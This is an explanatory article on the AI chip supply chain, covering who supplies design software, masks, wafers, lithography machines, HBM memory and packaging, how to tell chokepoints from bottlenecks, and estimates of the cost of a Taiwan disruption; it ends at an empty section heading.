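# The AI chip supply chain: hard-to-replace suppliers, scarce chipmaking tools and the limits on AI compute

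## How an AI chip is made and who makes each part

The AI chip supply chain is the network of companies that design, manufacture, package and install the processors used to train and run AI models. These processors are called AI accelerators or AI chips, and the best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). No company makes an AI chip alone. Nvidia, the largest seller, owns no chip factory. It designs its chips and pays other firms to make them, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, with machines from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States.

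Several of these suppliers have few rivals, and at least one has none. Analysts therefore argue that many firms can design an AI chip but few can make one, and that the scarcest input is a machine for printing circuits that only the Dutch company ASML sells. If they are right, a few factories determine how fast the world's AI computing power can grow, and governments with influence over those factories can influence AI too. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how the chips are made.

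Nvidia's Rubin GPU is a useful example because it is current and Nvidia has named many of the firms that help make it. Nvidia (2026) announced on 31 May that Vera Rubin, the computer system built around the chip, was ramping up to full production. In November it reported that volume shipments had begun in the third quarter.

### Design and masks

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries microscopic switches, called transistors, and the wires that connect them. Nvidia says its Rubin chip has 336 billion transistors, too many to place by hand. Engineers write code that describes what the circuit should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the code into a physical layout, simulates the design and checks it for errors before manufacturing begins. Designing a chip of this size takes years.

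Three companies dominate the software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens of Germany, whose EDA arm was once the American firm Mentor Graphics. Nvidia lists all three as partners. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), puts the combined share of the top three firms at 74% in 2025. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, by Ashley Lin, gives the United States 96% of the market, using data from about 2021 collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project. The two figures are compatible because Lin's covers every American supplier.

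The finished layout is a stack of drawings, one for each layer of the chip. A mask shop turns each drawing into a mask (also photomask or reticle), a plate that works like a stencil for light. Machines draw the pattern onto the plate with a beam of electrons. Some firms use such a beam to draw prototypes straight onto silicon, but this is far too slow for mass production. With a mask, the beam draws the pattern once and light copies it thousands of times. Japan's JEOL and NuFlare make 91% of electron-beam lithography tools, according to Lin's figures, and Japanese firms supply 53% of advanced masks, American firms 40% and Taiwanese firms 7%. The largest chipmakers also run their own mask shops.

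A speck on a mask reappears on every chip that the mask prints, so masks need inspection before use. Mask inspection is a small, specialized industry. KLA of the United States is a leading company in chip inspection generally, and Lasertec of Japan sells machines that inspect the most advanced masks with the same kind of light that chipmakers later use to print from them.

### The wafer and the fab

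Chipmakers print circuits on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm (12 inches) across. Five companies sell about 90% of the world's silicon wafers, according to Akimitsu. The five usually listed are Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. A die is the piece of the wafer that holds one chip's circuitry, both before and after a saw cuts it out.

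A chip factory is called a fab. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips that other firms have designed, and Rubin's foundry is TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. It makes the GPU on its 3 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. "3 nm" (three nanometres, or billionths of a metre) names a process node, meaning a generation of manufacturing technology. Node names once matched the size of something on the chip, but now they work more like model years. For example, the chips that TSMC markets as "4 nm" belong to its 5 nm family.

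In the *Methodology* for its chip-components dataset, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that a 3 nm wafer sells for about $20,000, within a range of $17,000 to $22,000. Epoch AI divides TSMC's 3 nm revenue by that price to get roughly 400,000 wafers for the last quarter of 2025.

Inside the fab, each wafer goes round and round the same cycle. The shares below are Lin's, from about 2021.

1. A deposition machine lays a thin film of metal, insulator or other material over the whole wafer. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, make 91% of the machines that do this with plasma (electrically charged gas). Japan's Kokusai and Tokyo Electron make 84% of those that do it in a heated tube.
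2. A coating machine, which the industry calls a track, spreads photoresist over the film. Photoresist is a liquid that changes chemically where light strikes it, and most of the advanced kinds come from Japanese chemical companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo. Two more Japanese firms, Tokyo Electron and Screen, make 96% of the tracks.
3. A lithography machine exposes the wafer: it shines light through the mask, or reflects light off it, and so prints the mask's pattern in the resist. The machine covers a patch of 26 by 33 mm, moves along and repeats this dozens of times until it has covered the wafer.
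4. The track develops the resist, much as a darkroom develops a photograph. A solvent washes part of it away and leaves the pattern standing.
5. An etching machine eats into the film wherever the resist has gone. Advanced chips need "dry" etching, which uses plasma instead of liquid and cuts finer detail. Applied Materials and Lam make 84% of the dry etchers for conducting materials; for insulators Tokyo Electron has 60% and Lam 36%.
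6. A cleaning machine strips off the remaining resist and the debris. Screen and Tokyo Electron have 72% of the market for wet etching and cleaning tools, and Lam has 16%.

The next round then begins with a new film. Some rounds include further treatments. For example, ion implanters fire atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, and rapid thermal processing tools briefly heat the wafer. The heating tools are important despite their low profile, because several steps depend on them and three suppliers (Applied Materials, Mattson and Veeco) make 90% of them.

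### Why a 3 nm wafer needs about 70 layers

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a 3 nm wafer has "70 or so" layers of lithography, about 20 of them using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Both counts are rough, and reliable to little better than an order of magnitude.

The number is large because a chip has many layers, with the transistors at the bottom and many levels of wiring above them. In Patel's example, one pattern forms a set of parallel metal lines, the next forms holes for vertical connections, and the one above that forms lines at right angles to the first. Every wiring level therefore takes at least two patterns, one for holes and one for lines, and each pattern needs its own mask and its own pass through the cycle. The transistors need many more because their shapes are more complicated.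 Where features are too close together for one exposure to separate them, the fab splits a single layer over two or more rounds of patterning, which raises the total further. The consultancy Deloitte describes this technique as standard for the most delicate features of modern AI chips.

Only the finest layers, which contain the transistors and the lowest wires, need EUV. The wires get wider towards the top of the chip, where a cheaper machine can print them well enough using deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. By Patel's numbers, about 50 of the 70 layers use DUV. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Its one competitor in ArF immersion machines, the most advanced type of DUV machine, is Nikon of Japan, which had 9% of the market in Lin's data.

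All these patterns have to land on top of one another. Patel puts the permissible error between layers at around 3 nm, after dozens of intervening steps of depositing, etching and cleaning. The whole process runs to thousands of steps, and lithography alone accounts for about 30% of the cost of an advanced logic chip. ("Logic" is the industry's word for chips that calculate, as opposed to chips that store.)

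Engineers commonly estimate that the wafer spends a day to a day and a half in the fab per mask layer, which would mean ten to fifteen weeks for 70 layers. This is a rule of thumb, and TSMC's own figure may differ.

Yield is the fraction of dies on a finished wafer that work. It matters a great deal for AI chips because their dies are so big. A single badly placed defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. The trade site Wccftech describes Rubin's two dies as "reticle-sized", meaning that each fills nearly all of the 26 by 33 mm area that a lithography machine can print at once. A wafer has the area of about 82 such rectangles, but fewer fit because it is round. Epoch AI says a wafer produces "dozens" of usable dies. At the $20,000 wafer price, each usable die would cost about $400 if there were 50 and $800 if there were 25. Testing the wafer and sawing it into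 dies takes another one to four weeks.

### Memory

TSMC makes the logic dies, but other companies make the memory. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of DRAM dies that sits close beside the processor, with a very large number of connections so that data can flow quickly. Each Rubin GPU has eight 36 GB stacks of HBM4, the newest generation, for a total of 288 GB.

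Memory makers process DRAM wafers in their own fabs, using the same cycle of films, resist and etching but with fewer EUV layers. Only three companies make memory at this level: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Nvidia's chief executive confirmed in June 2026 that all three would supply Rubin. Tech Times' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* (2026) reports analysts' estimates that SK hynix would supply 60 to 70%, Samsung 25 to 30% and Micron the rest. These estimates predate full production, and Nvidia has not published the actual allocation.

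High-bandwidth memory (HBM), not the processor, was the largest component cost across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon by the end of 2025. It made up about two-thirds of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

### Packaging

Packaging turns loose dies into a component ready to mount on a circuit board. For an ordinary chip, this means adding a protective case and electrical contacts. An AI chip needs advanced packaging because the wiring between its processor and memory is too dense for an ordinary package. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that contains only fine wiring. The interposer sits on a substrate, a small, stiff board that spreads the connections far enough apart to match the server's circuit board.

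The substrate's layers of wiring need an insulating film between them. The standard film is Ajinomoto build-up film (ABF), from a Japanese food company better known for the seasoning MSG. Substrate makers buy the film and build boards from it. Nvidia's substrate suppliers include Kinsus of Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus would expand its ABF substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. Production is due to start in the second half of 2027, with the full addition due in the third quarter of 2028.

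TSMC does most of the advanced packaging itself. Amkor of the United States and SPIL of Taiwan also package chips for Nvidia, and 3D InCites (2026) reports that Nvidia and Amkor plan to expand packaging and testing in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks. Packaging mistakes are expensive because a failed package can mean scrapping good logic dies and memory.

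The stages add up to 19 to 27 weeks from blank wafer to finished accelerator, if the rule of thumb for the fab holds. The memory doesn't lengthen this if it arrives in time for packaging.

### From package to data centre

Customers buy Rubin mostly as a rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 of Nvidia's Vera central processors and 576 stacks of HBM4. More companies assemble these systems than carry out any earlier step in the supply chain. Nvidia lists Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell, HPE, Supermicro and about twenty others as building Vera Rubin systems or supplying storage and software for them, and says its partners include more than 350 factories in 30 countries.

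Shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month, or 72,000 GPUs, by 1 December 2026, according to an Nvidia executive's talk reported by 박 (2026) in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* for the Korean news site iNews24. A 100-megawatt data centre built to Nvidia's specification holds about 40,000 Rubin GPUs, so a month's shipments at that rate would fill about 180 megawatts of data centres. Nvidia and Foxconn plan to sell containers of seven ready-assembled racks, which Nvidia says cuts the work on a prepared site from about six months to as little as 14 days.

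### Suppliers and their shares

The table puts a date on each share, because they come from different years and some are old.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Country | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator design | Nvidia | United States | 86% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany | 74% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced masks | Several firms | Japan, United States, Taiwan | 53%, 40%, 7% | c. 2021 | Lin |
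| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Plasma deposition machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research | United States | 91% | c. 2021 | Lin |
| Resist-coating machines | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Japan | 96% | c. 2021 | Lin |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| DUV immersion machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan | 91%, 9% | c. 2021 | Lin |
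| Dry etching, conductors | Applied Materials, Lam Research | United States | 84% | c. 2021 | Lin |
| Dry etching, insulators | Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | Japan, United States | 60%, 36% | c. 2021 | Lin |
| Logic wafers, 5 nm and below | TSMC | Taiwan | about 90% | 2024–25 | Epoch AI |
| HBM | SK hynix (then Samsung, Micron) | South Korea, United States | about 57% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | Taiwan | 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |

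Akimitsu took the packaging and design-software shares from the market-research firm TrendForce and the HBM share from its competitor Counterpoint. Akimitsu also reports a concentration index (the sum of the squared percentage shares) of 4,174 for the HBM market. With three firms and a leader at 57%, the only whole-number shares that fit are 22% and 21% for the other two. So Samsung and Micron were about level across all HBM in 2025, whereas the analysts estimate that Samsung is well ahead for Rubin. A supplier's share can shift a lot between one generation of memory and the next.

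The packaging figure depends on which work and products are counted. CoWoS is TSMC's own technology, and Epoch AI names only TSMC as its supplier, so the 10% left over from a 90% share presumably belongs to outside firms that do part of the work or sell something similar.

The table's entry for logic wafers differs from Akimitsu's figure, which is 92% of leading-edge production for Taiwan. Akimitsu dates that figure to 2025, but the research behind it is from 2021. Epoch AI's estimate of 85 to 95% is newer, but it covers TSMC rather than Taiwan, so it includes any production at TSMC's plants abroad.

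The toolmakers' market shares are the least certain of these figures. Lin did not expect newer data to change them dramatically, but they may have changed considerably in the five years since. China's AMEC was already making dry etchers for TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm lines at the time, though not for the finest features.

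## What makes a supplier a chokepoint, a bottleneck or a single point of failure

Market share alone doesn't show how hard a supplier is to replace. Japanese firms sell 88% of the world's wafer handlers, which move wafers around a fab, according to Lin's data. TSMC has 90% of advanced packaging. Buyers could probably replace the Japanese wafer handlers, because the machines are fairly simple and firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make them, but nobody could quickly replace TSMC's packaging. People who write about chips often use "concentrated", "chokepoint", "bottleneck" and "single point of failure" interchangeably, though the terms mean different things.

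### Four definitions

**Concentration** is the extent to which a few sellers hold a market. Economists usually measure it with the same sum of squared percentage shares that Akimitsu reports for HBM, called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI):

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

For the most advanced DUV machines, where ASML has 91% of the market and Nikon 9%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is 91² + 9² = 8,362. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, here 1.2. Akimitsu calculates an index of 2,030 for chip-design software and 8,100 for TSMC's type of packaging.

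The index depends on what counts as one seller. For developers of frontier AI models in 2025, Akimitsu gives about 490 when each company counts separately. Counting by country gives nearly 4,000, because Chinese developers released 48% of that year's models and American ones 41%. Counting companies is more useful to a buyer worried about prices, and counting countries to one worried about export bans or earthquakes.

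**A chokepoint** is a step in the supply chain whose controller can deny it to others because no substitute is available in time. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this "chokepoint effect" in 2019 as a power of states that have jurisdiction over the central points of an economic network. For example, China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply.

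**A bottleneck** is the input that limits total output at a given moment. It can exist without a monopoly. According to Akimitsu, a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection. This wait can delay data centres even though no firm dominates electricity supply. People also use the word loosely for anything scarce. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel names logic, memory and power, but in the strict sense only one of them limits output at a time, unless two tie.

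**A single point of failure** is a place or facility whose loss, whether from war, fire or flood, stops everything that depends on it. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used nearly this phrase about Taiwan in January 2026. He said Taiwan makes 97% of high-end chips, which is slightly above industry estimates.

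### Output as a minimum

An accelerator with too little memory can't make up for it with extra packaging. If L logic dies, M memory stacks and P packaging slots are available in a month, and each accelerator needs a, b and c of them, then

output = min(L/a, M/b, P/c).

Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief. A Rubin GPU has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and takes one packaging slot. The monthly supply figures below are invented.

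| | Logic dies ÷ 2 | HBM stacks ÷ 8 | Packaging slots | Output | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 240,000 ÷ 2 = 120,000 | 800,000 ÷ 8 = 100,000 | 110,000 | 100,000 | Memory |
| 25% more memory | 120,000 | 1,000,000 ÷ 8 = 125,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 | Packaging |
| Then 20% more packaging | 120,000 | 125,000 | 132,000 | 120,000 | Logic |

The memory makers expand by a quarter, but output rises by only a tenth because packaging becomes the limit. Once packaging expands too, the supply of logic dies becomes the limit. At the start, making more logic dies would only have added to the 40,000 already left over each month.

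Real production is more flexible than the formula. Leftover dies can be stored, so a brief shortage mostly delays output. Designers can also change how many parts each chip needs. If each GPU used six memory stacks instead of eight, the original 800,000 stacks would be enough for about 133,000 GPUs, and output would rise to the packaging limit of 110,000. However, each GPU would have less memory and would perform worse on some tasks.

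### Why a cheap part can stop an expensive product

The price of a minor input hardly affects the price of the finished product. ABF, Ajinomoto's insulating film for substrates, accounts for about 30% of the cost of a substrate's materials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*. If the film's price rose 30%, the materials would cost about 9% more. If those materials made up 1% of an accelerator's cost (an invented figure), the accelerator would cost about 0.09% more.

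Without the film, however, the substrate maker can't build the board on which the logic dies and eight memory stacks are mounted. In the formula, the film is one more term in the minimum, and its price doesn't appear. Akimitsu likewise concludes that the danger with minerals is losing the input, since paying more for it barely matters.

I think a monopoly is also more likely to last when its product is cheap. A buyer who switches to a rival film saves very little and risks ruining packages full of finished dies and memory.

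A problem with even a minor input can cost manufacturers far more than the input itself. In early 2019, a faulty batch of photoresist spoiled wafers at one of TSMC's fabs. TSMC estimated that the incident would cut that quarter's revenue by about $550 million, although it expected to recover most of the sales later. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, estimated that a year without Taiwanese chips would cost Taiwan's chip firms $42 billion in revenue and electronics makers up to $500 billion, about twelve times as much (cited in Taipei Times, 2021).

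### How to tell whether a supplier is replaceable

How hard a supplier is to replace depends first on whether it has qualified rivals with spare capacity. A rival is qualified once the customer has tried its part in the customer's own process and found it reliable. If there are no such rivals, the time needed to qualify one becomes important. Tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have but no manual contains, can make this take much longer, because a newcomer has to learn by failing. The customer may also be able to redesign its product to avoid needing the part. Stocks of the part give the customer time to qualify a new supplier or redesign the product.

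A rough rule combines these tests. Production stops for about

min(time to repair, time to replace) − stocks,

or not at all if the result is negative. With twelve weeks of stock, an eight-week outage does no harm. A thirty-week outage costs eighteen weeks, unless a substitute arrives sooner. Partial substitutes and rationing soften the loss in practice. Research on natural disasters fits the general idea: the economists Barrot and Sauvagnat found in 2016, as Akimitsu recounts, that a disaster at a supplier hurts its customers most when its product is specific and hard to replace.

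### Ajinomoto's film

Ajinomoto has about 95% of the market for build-up film, so the market's HHI is at least 9,025. Its nearest competitor, Sekisui Chemical, has a low-single-digit share, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026*.

The concentration has been stable, but the shortages have come and gone. In 2021 Intel, Nvidia and AMD all warned that substrates were scarce, and Fortune (2021) reported that supplies would probably remain tight until at least 2025. But PC sales slumped in 2022, and by 2023 substrate makers had spare capacity, so the bottleneck disappeared without any change in who made the film.

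The insulating film used in chip substrates may be becoming a bottleneck again. AI chips need larger substrates with more layers, which use more film. Song (2026), in *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips*, cites an analyst's calculation that a panel 515 mm square yields 270 substrates of 830 mm² but only 20 of 10,000 mm². Ajinomoto's production lines were full in the second quarter of 2026, and Song reports that the company was giving priority to AI and other high-end products. Taiwanese substrate makers confirmed that Ajinomoto had raised film prices by 30%, according to DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%*.

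Making more film will take time. Ajinomoto plans to raise capacity by 50% by 2030, according to TrendForce (2025). TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) adds that the company should begin building another factory in 2028 and start production there in 2032. It is unclear how severe the shortage will be. Goldman Sachs expects substrate supply to fall short of demand by 21% in 2027 and 42% in 2028. Ajinomoto said in June 2026 that it could meet demand for the film through 2030, according to Digital Today. Both could be right if the shortage is in the factories that turn film into substrates, but full production lines and rationing make Ajinomoto's assurance less convincing.

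Three Chinese companies are trying to replace Ajinomoto's film. Customers take one to three years to test a new film, often longer than the supplier took to develop it. Huazheng, the most advanced of the three, reportedly has a line that can make 3 million square metres a year, about an eighth of Ajinomoto's current output, and plans to double that capacity. No Chinese film yet matches Ajinomoto's in the substrates with the most layers, which flagship AI chips use. Redesign has only slightly reduced the need for the film. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip reportedly uses a simpler arrangement that needs fewer layers. Glass-core substrates, often mentioned as the successor, replace only the middle of the board and still need film on both sides.

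In August 2026 a Chinese outlet reported, from unnamed sources, that Ajinomoto would cut supplies to mainland China by 30%. Tom's Hardware could confirm the shortage but not the cut, which every account attributed to rationing, not politics. The effect on a Chinese substrate maker would be the same either way. A monopolist that can't fill every order has to choose which customers go short, so a bottleneck gives it the power of a chokepoint even if it didn't want that power. Ajinomoto is less obviously a single point of failure, because it makes film at two sites, in Kawasaki and Gunma, and a fire at one would leave the other running. However, both are in the region around Tokyo, so a large enough earthquake might affect them together.

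### Ukrainian neon and North Carolina quartz

Neon looked like a serious weakness in 2022. The lasers in DUV lithography machines run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Reuters estimated that year that two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped production after Russia invaded.

Neon prices rose several times over, yet no major chipmaker is known to have halted production for lack of it. Chipmakers had stocks, and they had already looked for other suppliers and ways to use less neon after prices soared following Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Unlike ABF, neon is an element, so it is the same product from any supplier that purifies it sufficiently. Steelmakers with air-separation plants can collect it as a by-product, and South Korea's POSCO had started to do so. By October 2022 SK hynix said it bought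 40% of its neon in South Korea. Although the repair time was indefinite, chipmakers could replace the lost supply soon enough for stocks to cover most of the gap.

Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made of very pure quartz, because impurities in the quartz would get into the silicon. Most of the quartz for these crucibles comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, with estimates ranging from 70% to 90%. Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, operate there. They compete, so neither alone can cut off supply as a monopolist could, but the same bad weather could disrupt both.

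Hurricane Helene stopped production by both Sibelco and The Quartz Corp at Spruce Pine in late September 2024. It did more damage to roads, railways and power lines than to the mines, and Sibelco began to restart about two weeks later. The Quartz Corp said it had safety stocks in several places, and no general shortage of wafers followed. This shows that the world can do without Spruce Pine for a few weeks, but it is weak evidence that it could do so for much longer. A flood that ruined the processing plants for a year would have been a much harder test, and we can't predict the result because there is no public record of total quartz and crucible stocks.

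### A stoppage of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan

TSMC has had many short interruptions. A computer virus stopped some of its fabs for up to three days in 2018. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, TSMC said that more than 70% of its fab equipment was working again within ten hours. An earthquake in January 2025 cost it about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million). These events show that TSMC recovers well when its staff, power and supplies are available. They are weak evidence of how it would recover from a blockade or a war, which could remove all three.

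Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled a blockade of Taiwan and a war. The blockade stops Taiwan's chips from leaving, and the war also involves the United States and halts China's own chip exports. Both scenarios last a year, although the analysts think a blockade would end much sooner and a war could plausibly last a few months. They treat chips as a "golden screw", a part without which production stops, so industries that use chips shrink in proportion to the missing chips. In the blockade scenario, production falls by 60% for advanced electronics and 30% for goods such as cars.

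Industries that use chips directly account for 5.3% of world production, so the assumed cuts of 30% to 60% in their output would remove 1.6% to 3.2% of world production. The estimated total loss from a blockade is 5.3% of world GDP (the matching figures are a coincidence). The rest of that loss comes from effects on other industries, trade and financial markets.

Other estimates measure different things:

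- Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* adds up the activity at risk at the start of a blockade, using figures from around 2021. It assumes that an industry's revenue at risk is proportional to the share of its chips that come from TSMC, and it doesn't claim to estimate lost GDP.
- The consultancy McKinsey wrote a confidential report for the Semiconductor Industry Association in 2022. Mickle saw it and gives its results, but little of its method.
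- ITIF (2025), an American technology-policy institute, reports work by staff of the US International Trade Commission, who estimated the effect on prices. They thought American chip production could rise by 5% at most in response.

| Estimate | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | Over $2 trillion of activity at risk, including $1.6 trillion of company revenue |
| McKinsey, via Mickle | Loss of Taiwan's chips | Output down 11% in the US and 16% in China |
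| Bloomberg Economics | One-year blockade | GDP down 5.3% worldwide, 3.2% in the US, 8.9% in China |
| Bloomberg Economics | One-year US–China war | GDP down 9.6% worldwide ($10.6 trillion), 6.6% in the US, 11% in China |
| Trade commission staff, via ITIF | Major disruption of Taiwan's logic-chip trade | Prices for US buyers up 59% |

The pandemic chip shortage is the closest thing to a real test, though it was much milder. It took about one percentage point off the American economy in 2021, according to a White House adviser cited in Fortune (2022). Rhodium Group reports that car production fell by about 13% in Europe and nearly 20% in Germany. Manufacturers also worked around missing chips. General Motors, for example, sold some cars without heated seats. The golden-screw rule doesn't account for such workarounds, so it probably overstates the loss for cars and appliances, at least if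 enough chips remain to ration.

Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks to run out within weeks if supply is cut off, while the McKinsey report found that many of the biggest American technology companies could operate for several months. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* proposed a 25% tax credit for chip inventories above 45 days. But a new fab takes years to build, so even a few months of stock would cover only a fraction of the gap. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that there are generally no good responses unless alternative capacity already exists.

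None of these estimates isolates AI chips, which are more exposed than most products. The minimum formula applies to them almost literally, because wafers made elsewhere can't compensate for the loss of Taiwan's share of packaging. When TSMC made Nvidia's first American AI chip in Arizona in October 2025, the chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. AI chips are also hard to stockpile during a boom, because buyers install them as soon as they arrive. But chips already in data centres would keep working, so a stoppage would halt the growth of computing power long before it reduced the amount in use.

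### How long ASML's machines would run without ASML

A fab that owns an EUV machine still depends on the machine's maker, ASML, which keeps engineers at or near its customers' fabs and supplies parts and software. ASML earned about €6.5 billion in 2024 from servicing and upgrading installed machines, nearly a quarter of its sales. The light source needs particular attention because it makes light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and the tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light.

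There is no public figure for how long an EUV machine would keep running without this support. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML could disable the machines remotely, and that they need such frequent upkeep that they would quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. "Quickly" could mean weeks or months, depending on which spare parts the fab has in stock and which one runs out first.

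Suppose a fab has 100 machines, each with a part that lasts six months and that only ASML can make. If the parts are half worn on average, the fab has no spares and no new parts arrive, it has 300 machine-months of use left. It could run all the machines, with the number still working falling to zero over six months, or it could park 75 and use their parts to keep 25 running for a year. Spare parts would add to the 300 machine-months, and an unrepaired drop in accuracy would reduce the useful total by spoiling wafers.

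DUV machines would probably last much longer. They are simpler, a second-hand market exists for older models, and independent engineers can do some of the repairs. ASML has said that about 95% of the lithography machines it sold over thirty years are still in use, though those machines had access to its support.

Servicing gives ASML, and any government that can instruct it, influence over machines sold years ago as well as new orders. If an army captured TSMC's fabs intact but lost access to that servicing, their EUV capacity would start to decline.

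## Why AI chip designs are plentiful and places to make them are not

OpenAI announced its first AI chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. The American chip company Broadcom helped design it, and TSMC makes it. The chip gives OpenAI an alternative to buying from Nvidia, but TSMC has no more wafers to sell than before, so OpenAI now competes with Nvidia for the same supply. Cases like this support the first premise of the argument about scarce factories, that a new designer increases demand for wafers without adding capacity to make them.

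Chipmaking capacity is limited for a few years at a time, but in the longer run more customers lead to more fabs. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion because customers wanted more chips than it could make. But TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, quoted in TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026), says a fab takes two to three years to build and another two to three to reach full production.

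### How design separated from manufacture

Until the 1980s most chip companies designed their own chips and made them in their own factories. Their engineers needed to know the factory well, because a layout that worked in one factory might fail in another. In 1980 the computer scientists Carver Mead and Lynn Conway published a textbook that reduced much of this knowledge to simple rules, such as how wide a wire must be and how far it must be from the next one. Anyone who followed the rules could draw a working circuit without knowing how the factory would make it.

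Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to make only other companies' chips. A modern foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a set of files containing the rules, mathematical models of the transistors and other data that design software needs. With a kit and the software, a company can design chips for a factory it doesn't own. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its own count, quoted by the industry forum SemiWiki.

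More than twenty companies manufactured the most advanced logic chips at the start of the 2000s, but each new process cost more than the last, and one company after another dropped out. AMD spun off its fabs in 2009 as GlobalFoundries, which gave up developing a 7 nm process in 2018. That left TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the leading edge. Foundries made it cheaper to enter chip design, but they also concentrated manufacturing, because a foundry with hundreds of customers can spread the cost of a fab over far more chips than a company that makes only its own.

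### Who designs AI chips and who makes them

The table lists the main designers of AI accelerators and some smaller ones. Several have newer chips in development.

| Designer | Chip | Foundry and process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rubin | TSMC, 3 nm | Volume shipments since the third quarter of 2026 |
| AMD | Instinct MI350 series | TSMC, 3 nm | On sale since 2025; 2 nm successor announced for 2026 |
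| Google | TPU v7 (Ironwood) | TSMC, 3 nm | Available to cloud customers since late 2025 |
| Amazon | Trainium 3 | TSMC, 3 nm | Available to cloud customers since December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | TSMC, 3 nm | Announced in January 2026, for Microsoft's own data centres |
| Meta | MTIA, second generation | TSMC, 5 nm | In use inside Meta since 2024 |
| OpenAI, with Broadcom | Jalapeño | TSMC | In mass production by September 2026 |
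| Tesla | AI5 | TSMC and Samsung | Planned |
| Huawei | Ascend 910C | SMIC (China), 7 nm | On sale since 2025 |
| Cerebras (start-up) | WSE-3 | TSMC, 5 nm | On sale since 2024 |
| Groq (start-up) | First-generation LPU | GlobalFoundries, 14 nm | In use; Groq chose Samsung for its next chip |

Nine of the eleven designers use TSMC. Even Intel, which owns leading-edge fabs, had TSMC make its Gaudi 3 accelerator. Wei said in October 2026 that everyone in AI works with TSMC, according to the transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Huawei is an exception because American export rules have kept it from ordering from TSMC openly since 2020.

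A chip designer can avoid the queue for TSMC's best wafers and HBM. Groq's first chip did so by using an old manufacturing process and keeping its data in memory on the chip itself. However, each chip held so little data that a large language model had to be spread over hundreds of them. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025.

The list also makes design look more widespread than it is. Google, Meta and OpenAI all use Broadcom, which turns a customer's plan into a physical layout, supplies difficult circuits such as those that move data on and off the chip, and deals with the foundry. A company can therefore have "its own chip" while buying much of the engineering from a firm that also works for its competitors. *Masters of the Supply Chain*, by the technology analyst Bajarin (2026), puts the order backlog for this kind of full custom-chip service at a record $162 billion.

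### What a design costs and what a fab costs

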